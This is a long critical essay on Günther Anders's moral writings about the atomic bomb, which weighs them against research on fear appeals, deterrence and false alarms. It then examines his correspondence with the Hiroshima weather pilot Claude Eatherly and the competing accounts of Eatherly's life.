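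He wanted people to be just as stubborn about other words and to object to cheerful code names, such as "Operation Grandpa" for a hydrogen bomb explosion. He also wanted them to "sabotage" purely tactical discussions, in which the possible end of the world is a pawn among pawns, even if others laughed at them as politically immature.

Anders also argued that people should stop calling the explosions in the Pacific experiments. An experiment, he wrote, stays within a laboratory. The designers of these explosions were trying to make the blast and the fallout as large as possible, so they were finding out how far they could extend the effects beyond any laboratory. The fallout of 1954 poisoned Japanese fishermen, which Anders regarded as a historical event rather than an experimental result. He concluded that the decision to use the bomb had already been made, although governments claimed it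 still lay ahead.

This definition is too narrow. Doctors try out new drugs on people outside the laboratory, and nobody objects to the word. But the patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and the doctors can stop it. Neither was true of the fishermen. Under the treaty of 1963, the three nuclear powers that signed it moved their tests underground, which enclosed them again, more or less as Anders's definition required.

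### A conscience for instruments

Anders condensed all this into one commandment, that people should have and use only things whose "inherent maxims" they could adopt as their own and want as a general law. It was a version of the rule he had adapted from Kant in 1956.

In Immanuel Kant's ethics, a maxim is the rule a person acts on. Kant's test is whether the person could want everyone to act on it. His example is a man who needs money and borrows it with a promise to repay, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not borrow by making one. Because his rule works only as long as others do not follow it, it fails the test, and he must not act on it.

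Kant was testing what a person intends. Anders thought that this had become nearly useless, because people now treat one another through instruments, and an instrument treats people in its own way whatever its owner intends. A high official in a nuclear programme could search his conscience and find nothing particularly evil there. If he examined his bombs, Anders wrote, he would find "herostratism" on a cosmic scale. (Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to make himself famous.)

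The new test therefore adds a step to Kant's. One first asks what the thing does to people whenever it works as designed, no matter who owns it, and writes this down as a rule. One then asks whether one could adopt the rule, and whether everyone could.

A landmine shows how this works. The soldier who lays it may intend only to stop enemy troops, but the rule of the mine is to maim whoever steps on it, this year or in thirty years. Hardly anyone would adopt that rule as their own. In 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty against such mines, largely because they harm soldiers and children indiscriminately.

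With most other things the test gives no clear answer. The rule of a kitchen knife might be to cut vegetables or to cut whatever is in front of it, and the knife itself doesn't determine which. A rocket can carry a warhead or a weather satellite. The test works best on things whose owners have little choice about whom they harm. Nobody can control where a hydrogen bomb's fallout goes, so the commandment fits the bomb, for which Anders invented it, better than it fits technology in general.

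### What remains when the bombs are gone

The last rules caution against relief. Anders expected people to celebrate an end to testing, and warned them that a state might stop simply because it had tested enough, since there is no point in making mankind "deader than dead". He was right to be wary, because the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground after the 1963 treaty, each carrying out more tests than it had before, and kept building bombs.

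Halting production would not remove the danger either. Even if every existing bomb were destroyed, people would still know how to build more. Anders compared the blueprints to Plato's ideas, the eternal patterns of which physical things are only copies, and which survive when the copies are destroyed. Since people will always be able to make the bomb, the goal has to be a world that never uses it, "although there will be no day on which we couldn't". Humanity has to choose not to use the bomb every day for as long as it exists.

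Knowledge is less permanent than he assumed. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of what bomb designers know is unwritten skill and judgment, which could die out with them if nobody practised it. Something similar happened on a small scale in the 2000s, when the United States wanted to renew an ageing warhead and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records, and most of the people who had made the material were gone. Recovering the method took years and cost many millions of dollars.

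A country without bombs would also need plutonium or enriched uranium, and large plants to produce them, which other countries could notice. Anders was right that abolition is reversible, but wrong that production "could be resumed every day" in any sense that matters in a crisis. Missiles on alert today can be launched within minutes. In a disarmed world, a decision to use nuclear weapons would take months or years to carry out, giving people time to change their minds.

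### Widening the imagination by will

All of this depends on whether people can do the exercises. In his 1956 essay, Anders compared them to stretching, and thought that feelings had grown before in history, for example through music. He sounded less hopeful thirty years later in *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, written after the 1986 reactor accident. There he admitted that constant awareness of an invisible danger seems to be beyond our psychological capacity, though he still wanted people to teach one another to fear it.

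Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In 2016 Emily Teding van Berkhout and John Malouff pooled 18 randomised trials of empathy training and found a medium-sized improvement. But the participants, many of them students and health workers, were mostly learning to understand the person in front of them, a part of feeling that Anders thought already worked well enough.

A good film can do more than an exercise. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and noted in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", although he had received briefings on nuclear war for years. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed to the treaty, since he had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw it. But his reaction suggests that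 even a commander-in-chief may know the figures without having pictured them, as Anders claimed.

Mental health research gives more cause for concern about the daily repetition than Anders expressed. Therapists treat phobias by having patients face the thing they fear again and again while nothing bad happens, and the fear usually fades. Someone who thinks "Atom" every morning and then goes about his day as usual may lose his fear in much the same way.

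Anders saw that imagination might not be enough. In July 1959 Eatherly asked him whether nuclear scientists could be persuaded to refuse their work, and he answered that some would never realise the scale of what they were doing. But he added that most people who refrain from killing an irritating neighbour do so because they fear breaking a taboo and becoming outcasts, not because they love mankind. He saw the task as getting even people who lack moral passion or imagination to behave as if they had both. This remedy differs from the one in the "Commandments" and is more promising, because only some people need to widen their imagination and the others can follow a rule.

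### Whether fear leads to action

Psychologists have tested the courage to be afraid more thoroughly than any other part of Anders's programme, though mostly by studying fear appeals in health campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger, such as lung cancer, to get people to do something about it.

In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled the results of about a hundred studies of fear appeals. Stronger appeals were associated with more change in attitudes (a correlation of 0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15). These effects are all positive but small, since a correlation of 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

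Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, covered 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. They measured the effect as

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

and found a *d* of 0.29. This means that the average person who received the message ended up ahead of about 61 per cent of those who had not. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people how to protect themselves (0.43 against 0.21). They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found little sign that a great deal of fear works better than a moderate amount, which is bad news for the idea that fear should match the size of the danger.

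Witte had a theory of why it matters so much to have something to do. A person who hears of a danger first judges how serious it is, and then whether he can do anything effective about it. If he thinks he can, he tries to control the danger; otherwise he tries to control his fear, by looking away or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok put this to a stricter test in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the means of dealing with it, and that measured what people did, not just what they said. Threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could act effectively (*d* = 0.31), and this belief changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Only six studies qualified, and their results conflict with those of Tannenbaum and colleagues on whether fear alone achieves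 anything. But everyone in the dispute agrees that fear works better together with a remedy.

Anders gave his readers few practical steps. Most of the "Commandments" tell them what to think, what to say and which words to reject. In the last rule, Anders says that no treaty or disarmament will ever be enough. A reader who took all this to heart might well respond as Witte describes, by controlling his fear. Anders did look for ways to act. He wrote, travelled and campaigned, and he called for a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to make nuclear weapons, as some German workers had refused to make armaments in 1917 and 1918. Few of his readers could have taken part, because few worked in nuclear weapons factories.

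The experiments also dealt with different problems from the one Anders wrote about. A smoker can save his own life by quitting, and can see a doctor about it next week, but nobody can prevent a nuclear war without relying on strangers to do their part. Tannenbaum and colleagues found stronger effects for things people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, whereas Anders wanted something people would have to keep doing forever.

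Communities seem to behave like Witte's individuals. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who has developed Anders's ideas about catastrophe, cites an "inverse principle of risk evaluation", by which a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If so, part of what Anders called blindness comes from helplessness, and a workable proposal might reduce it more than a more terrifying description of the danger would.

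### Deterrence and the years without nuclear war

Defenders of nuclear weapons can say that Anders overlooked the bomb's purpose, which is to deter attack. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and the great powers have not fought a full-scale war with each other since then, after two such wars in the previous thirty years. On this view the bomb is a means after all, because it serves its end every day without exploding.

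Anders discussed deterrence only briefly in the "Commandments". He called people who defended the bomb on these grounds seducers, and said that there had never been things whose whole use was in not being used. At best, he said, some things had gone unused because the threat of using them was enough. This reply is weak because it concedes that a threat can be enough, which is what deterrence aims at.

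Anders had a better reply to the argument that years of peace show the danger has passed. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay that appeared in English long after his death, Anders (2019) argues that optimists mistake "not yet" for "never". The optimists believe the danger was greatest at the start, when one country had a monopoly and nobody had any experience with the bomb. Because humanity survived that period and each side now deters the other, they conclude that "the exam is already behind us". The early Christians expected the end daily and had to explain why it had not come, whereas Anders saw his task as stopping people from taking the delay as proof that it never would.

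If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent every year, humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through the past 81 years without one, which makes 5 per cent hard to believe. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance is 44 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent it is 92 per cent, so the record fits both of these lower figures quite well. But at 1 per cent a year a nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not, while at 0.1 per cent it is unlikely.

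The near misses are also hard to interpret. In November 1979 a training programme got into the American warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite indicated five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged, on little evidence, that it was a false alarm. A defender of deterrence can point out that in both cases people checked and nobody fired. Anders could answer that we cannot rely for ever on a system that depends on the right man being on duty.

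Deterrence also does not explain everything it gets credit for. The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral rule against using them had developed. American officials noticed the rule early and found it a nuisance. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the government must somehow remove the taboo. If Tannenwald is right, part of the long peace is due to the kind of rule that Anders described to Eatherly, and to the people who campaigned for it.

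The taboo may be weaker than it looks. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in 2015 about an imaginary war with Iran. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

The rest of the objection is still serious. Nuclear weapons may well have prevented a third world war, and Anders never weighed this against the danger. Dupuy remarks in *Anders et la menace nucléaire* that Anders wrote little on deterrence, though he supplied what one needs to understand it. Deterrence makes wars rarer but the worst war much worse. A war that killed all 8 billion people now alive would be more than a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War. Nuclear weapons would have to make world wars more than a hundred times rarer just to save as many lives as such a war would take, and nobody knows whether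 they do. The required reduction would be much smaller if the worst nuclear war would leave most of humanity alive.

### Warnings meant to come out false

Anders hoped to be wrong. "There is nothing more frightful than to be right", he wrote at the end of the "Theses". A self-defeating warning prevents the event it foretells if people heed it, and so can look mistaken afterwards. For example, when a traffic announcer predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road, and those who ignored him find it half empty.

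Anders illustrated the problem with a story about Noah, which Dupuy retells in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man in mourning may wear, and goes into the city. People gather and ask who has died. He tells them that many have, and that they are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn them today because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. In the evening a carpenter knocks at the door and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

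Noah gets his listeners to look at the flood as if it were already over, without telling them anything new about the weather. Dupuy built a theory on this idea and calls it enlightened doomsaying. He thinks we fail to act against catastrophes because we do not believe what we know, and that uncertainty is mostly an excuse. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible before August 1914, and perfectly natural once it had come.

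Dupuy blames the way we normally think about time. We picture the future as branching paths, and the catastrophe, as only one of them, does not seem quite real. If we avoid it, it never happens, and our efforts look pointless in retrospect. He proposes that we instead think of the future as fixed and imagine looking back from after the disaster.

This leads to a paradox. If the picture of a fixed disaster frightens people into preventing it, the disaster was not fixed, and there is no time after it from which to look back. Dupuy responds by adding a qualification. He says people should hold on to an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". There is always a small probability, ε, that prevention will fail. Prevention then works with a probability of 1 − ε, but only because ε is not zero, since people would lose the fear that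 makes them prevent the disaster if there were no danger at all.

The last point is sound, and it doesn't depend on the metaphysics. People who believe they have abolished a danger stop guarding against it, which is why Anders would not let his readers relax after a test ban. The fixed future is harder to accept. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down, and the carpenter in the story comes to the door because he thinks an ark might still work. If the research on fear is right, describing a disaster as settled is also risky, because it implies that nothing people do will help.

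### Telling a false alarm from a heeded one

When a disaster fails to arrive, the person who warned of it can always say that the warning worked. Dupuy quotes Hans Jonas, an old friend of Anders, as saying that it would be most unjust to mock alarmists afterwards, because having been wrong may have been their merit. That may be true, but someone who warned of a danger that never existed could make the same defence.

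Some warnings are easy to judge. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. We know that this was no false alarm because scientists could observe each step separately, including the chlorine and the hole over Antarctica. An accidental check came after 2012, when some factories in China began to release one of the banned gases again, and scientists at monitoring stations soon noticed that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly.

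In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They did not, mainly because farmers in Asia planted new varieties of wheat and rice. The book did not prevent the famine, since plant breeders had been working on these varieties since the 1940s and India was already importing the seed by the shipload in 1966.

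The computer problem of the year 2000 lies somewhere between. Old programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, so companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Almost nothing went wrong, even in Italy and Russia, which had spent far less. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But these countries also used fewer old programs and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone.

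People heeded Anders's warning about fallout from nuclear tests, and the amount of radioactive strontium in children's teeth fell after 1963. The effect of his warning about nuclear war is much harder to judge. Governments hardly behaved as if they had heeded it, since the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. We also can't compare our history with one in which nobody protested, and deterrence, the taboo against using nuclear weapons, or luck could each explain the 81 years without another nuclear attack.

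Someone who warns of an event that has never happened can help others judge the warning by saying beforehand what would show that the danger had shrunk. Anders did not do this, and his last rule hardly allowed it, since he would have expected his readers to be just as afraid in a world without bombs.

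## The letters to the Hiroshima pilot and the dispute over him

Claude Eatherly, whom newspapers around the world later called "the Hiroshima pilot", commanded the *Straight Flush*, a weather plane that flew ahead of the bomber on 6 August 1945. He reached Hiroshima at about 7:30 a.m., found little cloud over it, and sent a coded message advising the bomber's crew to attack the city, their primary target. The *Enola Gay*, under Paul Tibbets, dropped the bomb at 8:15. Eatherly was by then flying back to the island of Tinian and did not see the explosion.

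Other weather planes were checking Kokura and Nagasaki that morning, and if Hiroshima had been cloudy, the bomber would have gone to one of those cities. Three days later, smoke and haze obscured Kokura, and the second bomber attacked Nagasaki instead. Eatherly's message helped determine who died, but the United States would have used the bomb without him.

By 1959 Eatherly had twice tried to kill himself and had a record of odd crimes, such as holding up shops and leaving without the money. In May *Newsweek* reported that he was back in a veterans' hospital at Waco, Texas. Ronald Bryden recounts in *The Myth of Major Eatherly* (1962) that a psychiatrist there thought he was trying to atone for Hiroshima by provoking society to punish him. Anders, in Vienna, read about the case and wrote to him on 3 June.

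### Guilty without guilt

Anders told Eatherly that technology had created a new way of becoming guilty. People can now take part, "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they can neither see nor imagine. If they could imagine those effects, they could not approve of the actions. He called someone in this position "guiltlessly guilty".

The description has three conditions. The person contributes as part of a process others have planned, does not understand the effect at the time, and would have rejected it if he had understood it. The last condition excludes a man who would have taken part even with that understanding.

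Anders exaggerated in thinking that this kind of guilt had not existed in earlier, less technical times. German critics had long used the same phrase, *schuldlos schuldig*, for tragic heroes like Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father. But Oedipus's ignorance was extraordinarily bad luck, whereas a weather pilot's ignorance is a normal part of how an air force works, because his job requires him to know about the weather but not about the burns a bomb causes.

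Some years later the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Eatherly, as Anders saw him, resembled this driver, except that his plane had worked perfectly and had gone exactly where his superiors sent it.

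Eatherly may have had some idea of what the bomb would do. Two days before the mission, a naval officer, William Parsons, told the crews that it would probably destroy almost everything within three miles. In a note to *Burning Conscience*, the published letters between Eatherly and Anders, Anders wrote that Eatherly may have known something in an abstract sense, but that such knowledge was unreal. This follows from Anders's distinction between knowing and comprehending, but "guiltless" is a rather generous word for a man who had heard Parsons's warning.

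Everyone above him could make the same excuse. Anders granted this even for President Truman, who he said was in the same situation as Eatherly or a worse one. He faulted Truman for saying in an interview that he felt no pangs of conscience, and for saying on his 75th birthday that his one regret was not marrying sooner. So in practice Anders judged the two men less by what they did in August 1945 than by how they responded to it afterwards, and much therefore depended on what Eatherly's later life had really been like.

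### Why a failed repentance was consoling

Anders wrote that it is hard enough to come to terms with having harmed one person, and that Eatherly had left 200,000 dead. (The usual estimate is about 140,000 by the end of 1945.) Nobody can repent of so many deaths, because the Promethean gap applies to remorse as well. Eatherly's attempt therefore had to fail, and Anders told him not to reproach himself for failing.

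Anders also told Eatherly that his failure to feel what he had done was "consoling", explaining that he meant consoling for everyone else. A person who tries to feel it and fails at least notices the failure. Anders thought that only this daily experience of failing could take the place of repentance and keep someone from taking part in such a thing again. Most people never have the experience, because they treat a guilt that is too big as no guilt at all. Anders's example was Joe Stiborik, the radar operator on the *Enola Gay*, who had said, "For me it was just a bigger bomb."

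Eatherly had been a part in the machine, and had worked well as one, but had later tried to catch up with his act. Anders concluded that such a thing was possible, and that the rest of us must be able to do it too. Mathematicians would call this an existence proof. One black swan is enough to show that there are black swans, but it has to be a real swan. (The step from Eatherly to everyone else is loose in any case. That one man has run a mile in four minutes does not mean that the rest of us can.)

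Anders explained the crimes in the same way. In his view, Eatherly believed that he had helped to commit a massacre, but everyone called him a hero and nobody would listen to his confession. He therefore committed offences that his society did recognise as crimes, but it excused these too by calling him ill, which left him no better off. Anders blamed the doctors at Waco for explaining the guilt away, though one of them had suggested the idea that Eatherly wanted punishment. They disagreed with Anders mainly about whether such guilt was an illness.

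At the end of the letter, Anders suggested that Eatherly send a message to Hiroshima for the next anniversary, saying that he had not known then what he was doing but knew now. In the "Commandments", Anders had written of all mankind that "we know not what we are doing".

### Eatherly's answers

Eatherly wrote back on 12 June and proposed a long correspondence. He wrote that people could no longer leave the responsibility for their thoughts and actions to a party, a trade union, a church or the state. He also followed Anders's suggestion about the message, and in August he reported that he had told the people of Hiroshima that he was the major who gave the "go ahead", that he could not forget it, and that he asked them to forgive him. He told Anders that he had added "our" message, which he could never have phrased alone.

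Thirty young women scarred by the bomb wrote to the pilot that they felt no enmity and thought of him as "also a victim of war like us". Anders was delighted and took the letter as proof of what he had said about the survivors. The women dated it 24 July, two weeks before the anniversary of the bombing, and mentioned only that they had heard of the pilot's guilt and treatment, so it may not have been a reply to any message.

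Eatherly's explanations of his crimes changed. In the late summer of 1959 he wrote that he had been getting into trouble with the law to shatter his image as a hero. He thought society could not accept his guilt without recognising "its own far deeper guilt". In April 1960 he told the American Civil Liberties Union that he had acted in a confused state and was looking for punishment. A month later he described the same acts to Anders as his "method of rebellion against war". In July he gave another explanation and asked Anders never to use it. Anders cut the passage, remarking only that if it was correct, nobody could ever again legitimately call Eatherly insane.

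Eatherly may have had several motives, and over ten years he may have been confused at some times and calculating at others. But he gave all these explanations after Anders had sent him one, so they do not independently confirm Anders's. He also readily adopted other people's words. In July 1960 he asked if he could use the "Commandments" in a magazine article as part of his own philosophy, without naming Anders, because readers would doubt his sincerity if they thought that others wrote for him. Anders replied that Eatherly should either quote them openly or, less creditably, rewrite them until nobody could recognise the source.

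The most important letter here is one Eatherly wrote in August 1960 to a clergyman in the Japanese parliament. He described his role correctly, but he also wrote that the target had been a bridge beside a military headquarters, that he had expected the clouds to cover the city and save it, and that the bomb had missed by 3,000 feet and destroyed Hiroshima by mistake.

This account is wrong. The bridge stood in the middle of the city, and the planners had chosen it because a bombardier could easily see it from the air. The bomb exploded about 800 feet away, and a direct hit would have destroyed Hiroshima just as thoroughly. Clouds might have kept the bomber away, but they could not have protected anyone from the explosion. Anders had spent years explaining that people cannot picture such a weapon, yet he did not correct the story and only added a footnote on the unreliability of machines.

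Fifteen years after the mission, Eatherly was still writing about the atomic bomb as if someone could have aimed it at a headquarters and spared the town. This is fairly good evidence for what Anders said about the limits of imagination, but it gives little reason to think that Eatherly had grasped what he had done.

### Confinement at Waco

Eatherly had left the Air Force in 1947 and was officially a voluntary patient, but he could not leave the hospital. In the autumn of 1959 the hospital locked him up after he complained about how it was run. By January he was in the ward for violent cases, had tried to run away, and had to smuggle out his letters. When he asked for his release in April, his brother applied to have him committed. According to Eatherly, his brother gave political pressure over Eatherly's writings as the reason. At a hearing in May two doctors testified that Eatherly was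 still sick, and the judge asked to see him again if he was still in the hospital in 90 days.

Anders wrote to the brother, the doctor and the judge, and none of them replied. His letter to the doctor is the most careful in the book. In it he admitted that his picture of Eatherly might be distorted, since Eatherly perhaps wrote to him only in his best moments, and asked the doctor to correct it. He was less careful with the judge, to whom he wrote of "seeing a city vanish into nothingness", an experience Eatherly had not had.

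In October Eatherly wrote that his doctor had told him to stop writing against nuclear weapons and had said the hospital took orders from the Air Force and the State Department. He then walked out of the hospital. Police in Dallas arrested him in early December over a red light, and in January 1961 a court sent him back to Waco, this time against his will.

The journalist Robert Jungk, who wrote the foreword to the letters, claims that this court consisted entirely of psychiatrists nominated by the military authorities. Bryden says there was a jury, which is more likely, because Eatherly himself expected a jury trial in such cases. Ray Bell, a local reporter whom Jungk quotes, thought Eatherly was "probably the most intelligent person in the whole court room". Jungk admits that anyone reading another reporter's article about the hearing, in the same newspaper, would have thought Eatherly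 mentally unfit.

Anders found an explanation other than illness for every symptom. When Eatherly lost his temper with the hospital, Anders took it as proof that he was still full of life, and when Eatherly bore a disappointment quietly, Anders admired his stoicism. When Eatherly's letters became incoherent in the summer of 1960, Anders blamed the drugs. He told Eatherly that he considered people abnormal if they would *not* react abnormally to such an experience, a standard by which nothing Eatherly did could have counted as a sign of illness.

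The drugs may well have been to blame. In a single sentence of one of these letters, Eatherly wrote that he had been taking more tranquillisers and that the doctor had called him "hyper maniac", as his army record did. A psychiatrist could read the rush of plans in those letters as a symptom of mania and the drugs as its treatment.

### The opposite of Eichmann

Israeli agents had captured Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in May 1960. As an SS officer, he had organised the transport of Jews to the camps. At his trial in Jerusalem the next year, he said he had been a small cog and only obeyed orders. Anders thought Eatherly could have made the same excuse with far more justification, but refused to.

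Early in 1961 Anders contrasted Eatherly with Eichmann in an open letter to John F. Kennedy. "To be blameless in private life is child's play," he wrote, as George P. Elliott quotes in Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*. Anders argued that custom largely takes the place of conscience at home, and that people need courage when they face powers that make them conform and function along with everyone else. He thought Eatherly had shown that courage. In a later letter to Eatherly, he called him the "antipode of Eichmann", as Carolyn Taratko recounts in a sympathetic essay for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*.

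The contrast between Eatherly and Eichmann is weaker than it seems, because the two men had not been in the same position and did not differ only in how they behaved afterwards. Eatherly had planned and foreseen little, whereas Eichmann was not a cog. He planned the deportations, visited killing sites and knew where the trains were going. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth used the interviews he had given in Argentina to show that he was proud of his work and sorry that he had not finished it.

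Eichmann understated his part in the crime, whereas Eatherly insisted on his own, and his critics soon found that he had exaggerated it.

### The charge of exploitation

Bryden found *Burning Conscience* "extremely distasteful". He saw little difference between the Air Force, which had used Eatherly in 1945, and the disarmament campaigners who were using him now. Anders criticized modern technology for turning men into instruments, and Bryden thought Anders was doing the same to an unhappy and suggestible patient.

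Much in the letters supports this. Anders asked almost at once for permission to publish, and within three months he was sounding out his publisher about a biography he and Eatherly might write together. In the spring of 1960 a German magazine ran a lurid serial about Eatherly, including details of his mental illness, and Eatherly asked Anders to stop it. Anders sent a telegram and consulted lawyers. When that failed, he advised letting the matter drop, and Eatherly agreed. Anders thought the serial would turn millions of Germans against nuclear weapons, and that the indiscretions were worth accepting for that.

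But Anders also protected Eatherly. He warned him against a Hollywood film of his life, and he dismissed as nonsense the idea that Eatherly should go to Japan to lead the movement there, because he would be "a pawn and an exhibition-object". When a Japanese novelist wanted details of Eatherly's life, Anders refused to give them without Eatherly's consent. Eatherly wrote that Anders would never know how much he had needed someone like Anders to keep him alive. Anders seems to have been a real friend who also had a use for Eatherly, and at least with the magazine, he put that use ahead of the friendship.

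Bryden also objected that Anders, Jungk and Bertrand Russell, who wrote the preface, had judged Eatherly's sanity without meeting him. Russell thought no unbiased reader of the letters could doubt that Eatherly was sane. Bryden thought either a sane man or an intermittently psychotic one could have written them, and this seems right.

Bryden was just as worried about the officials. He could not see why a voluntary patient should be unable to leave a hospital, and the American information services could not tell him what the law was. When Anders asked the Attorney General, an assistant replied that the detention was a matter for the state of Texas. Bryden conceded that Eatherly might be exaggerating the pressure on him, or treating his own suspicions as things other people had admitted. But he thought the government's silence made the charge of political persecution look stronger than it perhaps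 was.

Bryden himself repeated part of the legend when he wrote that Eatherly had also led the mission that destroyed Nagasaki. Two years later, a reviewer for the same magazine, The Spectator, pointed out in *The Hero and the Villain* (1964) that Eatherly did not take off that day.

### Huie and Dugger

The reviewer was discussing *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) by the American journalist William Bradford Huie. Huie had noticed that none of Eatherly's admirers had gone to Texas to check the story, and he spent eighteen months checking it himself. He read service and hospital records and talked to Eatherly, his family and the men he had flown with.

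Time's *Atom-Age Martyr* summarises Huie's findings. Eatherly had come home hungry for recognition and annoyed that the crew of the *Enola Gay* got all of it. The Air Force eased him out for cheating in an examination. He then became involved in a plot to invade Cuba and make it the 49th state, and received a suspended sentence. He later sold petrol for Texaco, drank and passed bad cheques. Huie concluded that guilt over Hiroshima did not explain the crimes. In his account, Eatherly had learned that an odd crime would get him attention and a hospital bed instead of prison, and psychiatrists and reporters had supplied the story about guilt.

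Eatherly hurt his own case with some of his claims. He told Huie that in a hundred years people would remember only two Americans in connection with Hiroshima, himself and Truman, "The hero and the villain." He also claimed to have flown on the Nagasaki raid and to have passed the Texas bar examination. Even so, Time thought Huie took too much pleasure in attacking him and bullied a man who was "more used than using".

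Ronnie Dugger, a Texan journalist who knew and liked Eatherly, answered Huie in *Dark Star* (1967). He looked again at how Eatherly had cheated in an examination after the war, and found the method so strange that Eatherly was almost sure to get caught. The cheating looks more like the later hold-ups than ordinary dishonesty. Dugger also rejected Anders's portrayal of Eatherly as a martyr. He thought that Eatherly had been ill at times, that the authorities had mostly treated him decently, and that his interest in world peace was a mixture of vanity and real concern.

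Elliott, who compares the three books in Commentary, calls each less bad than the one before. He thinks Anders was right about Hiroshima but wrong about Eatherly, and that Huie was wrong about Hiroshima and too eager to convict Eatherly. He prefers Dugger's book, but thinks it excuses Eatherly by making everyone else out to be just as much of a mess. Elliott adds that each man did Eatherly some good. Anders intruded on him but gave him a mission in life. Huie despised him but held him responsible for what he did, which is a form of respect, and Dugger treated him as someone he liked.

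Elliott is unfair to Anders when he writes that none of those who spread the story of the martyr took the trouble to ask about the facts. Anders sent questions to Eatherly, who answered from Waco, and to Eatherly's brother and doctor, who never replied. He also wrote to Ray Bell, the local reporter, who wrote back. But he asked Eatherly, the brother and the doctor mainly about Eatherly's legal status and health, and did not ask them whether the story of the war and the crimes was true.

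### What the record supports

Accounts of Eatherly conflict on many points, but some facts are not in serious dispute. He flew the weather plane and sent the message. He left the Air Force in 1947, spent years in and out of hospital, and committed crimes that gained him almost nothing. From January 1957 the Veterans Administration rated him 100 per cent disabled by a mental illness connected with his service.

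| Subject | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Service before 1945 | Thirteen months of Pacific patrols and a breakdown in 1943 (Jungk, in Eatherly and Anders) | Served in the United States until he joined the atomic bomb unit (Time, from Huie) |
| The Bikini tests of 1946 | Flew into a mushroom cloud (Commentary) | Tried out for the tests and lost the competition (Time, from Huie) |
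| Nightmares | His wife told of him waking and screaming (Bryden) | His wife said he slept like a log (Time, from Huie) |
| Pension | He would not touch it (a poem by John Wain, which Bryden quotes) | He drew $132 a month, later twice as much (Jungk, in Eatherly and Anders) |
| His children after the divorce | Paid towards their education of his own accord (Jungk, in Eatherly and Anders) | Failed to support them (Huie, in Commentary) |

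The two accounts of Bikini may both be true, since crews competed to drop the bomb there and other planes flew as well. Either way, Eatherly wanted to take part. This is hard to reconcile with his telling the Japanese clergyman that he had vowed, on the flight home from Hiroshima, to spend his life getting rid of nuclear weapons.

Eatherly's breakdown may also have had a cause at Bikini that neither Anders nor Huie made much of. According to Elliott, Eatherly and his crew were over-exposed to radiation there. The next year his wife miscarried an abnormal foetus, and tests showed that an unusual number of his sperm were abnormal. (They later had two healthy children.) He began to drink heavily after the miscarriage, if the order of events in *Time* is right. He may have broken down because the bomb made him fear for his own family. If so, he resembled the fishermen of the *Lucky Dragon* more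 than a penitent.

Nobody has settled whether Eatherly felt guilty about Hiroshima before doctors and journalists told him that he did. Jungk writes, without naming a source, that around 1950 Eatherly was sending banknotes to Hiroshima with letters in which he alternately condemned himself and made excuses. The press took up the story only in 1957, so one of those letters, postmarked before then, would be stronger evidence for Anders's case than his whole correspondence with Eatherly.

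Some recent writers have been kinder to Eatherly than Huie was. Anne Harrington, a scholar of international relations at Cardiff University, accepts the accounts of his discharge for cheating and his Cuban adventure but thinks his remorse was profound. She told Zachary Suri, in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (2025), that about 90 people took part in dropping the two bombs and that only Eatherly struggled with it for any length of time. She added that people argued even then about whether he was a malingerer. Other accounts remain hostile. Air & Space's *Onboard the Enola Gay* describes him as an unstable man whom activists "got hold of", and says he damaged Tibbets's reputation by passing himself off as the Hiroshima pilot.

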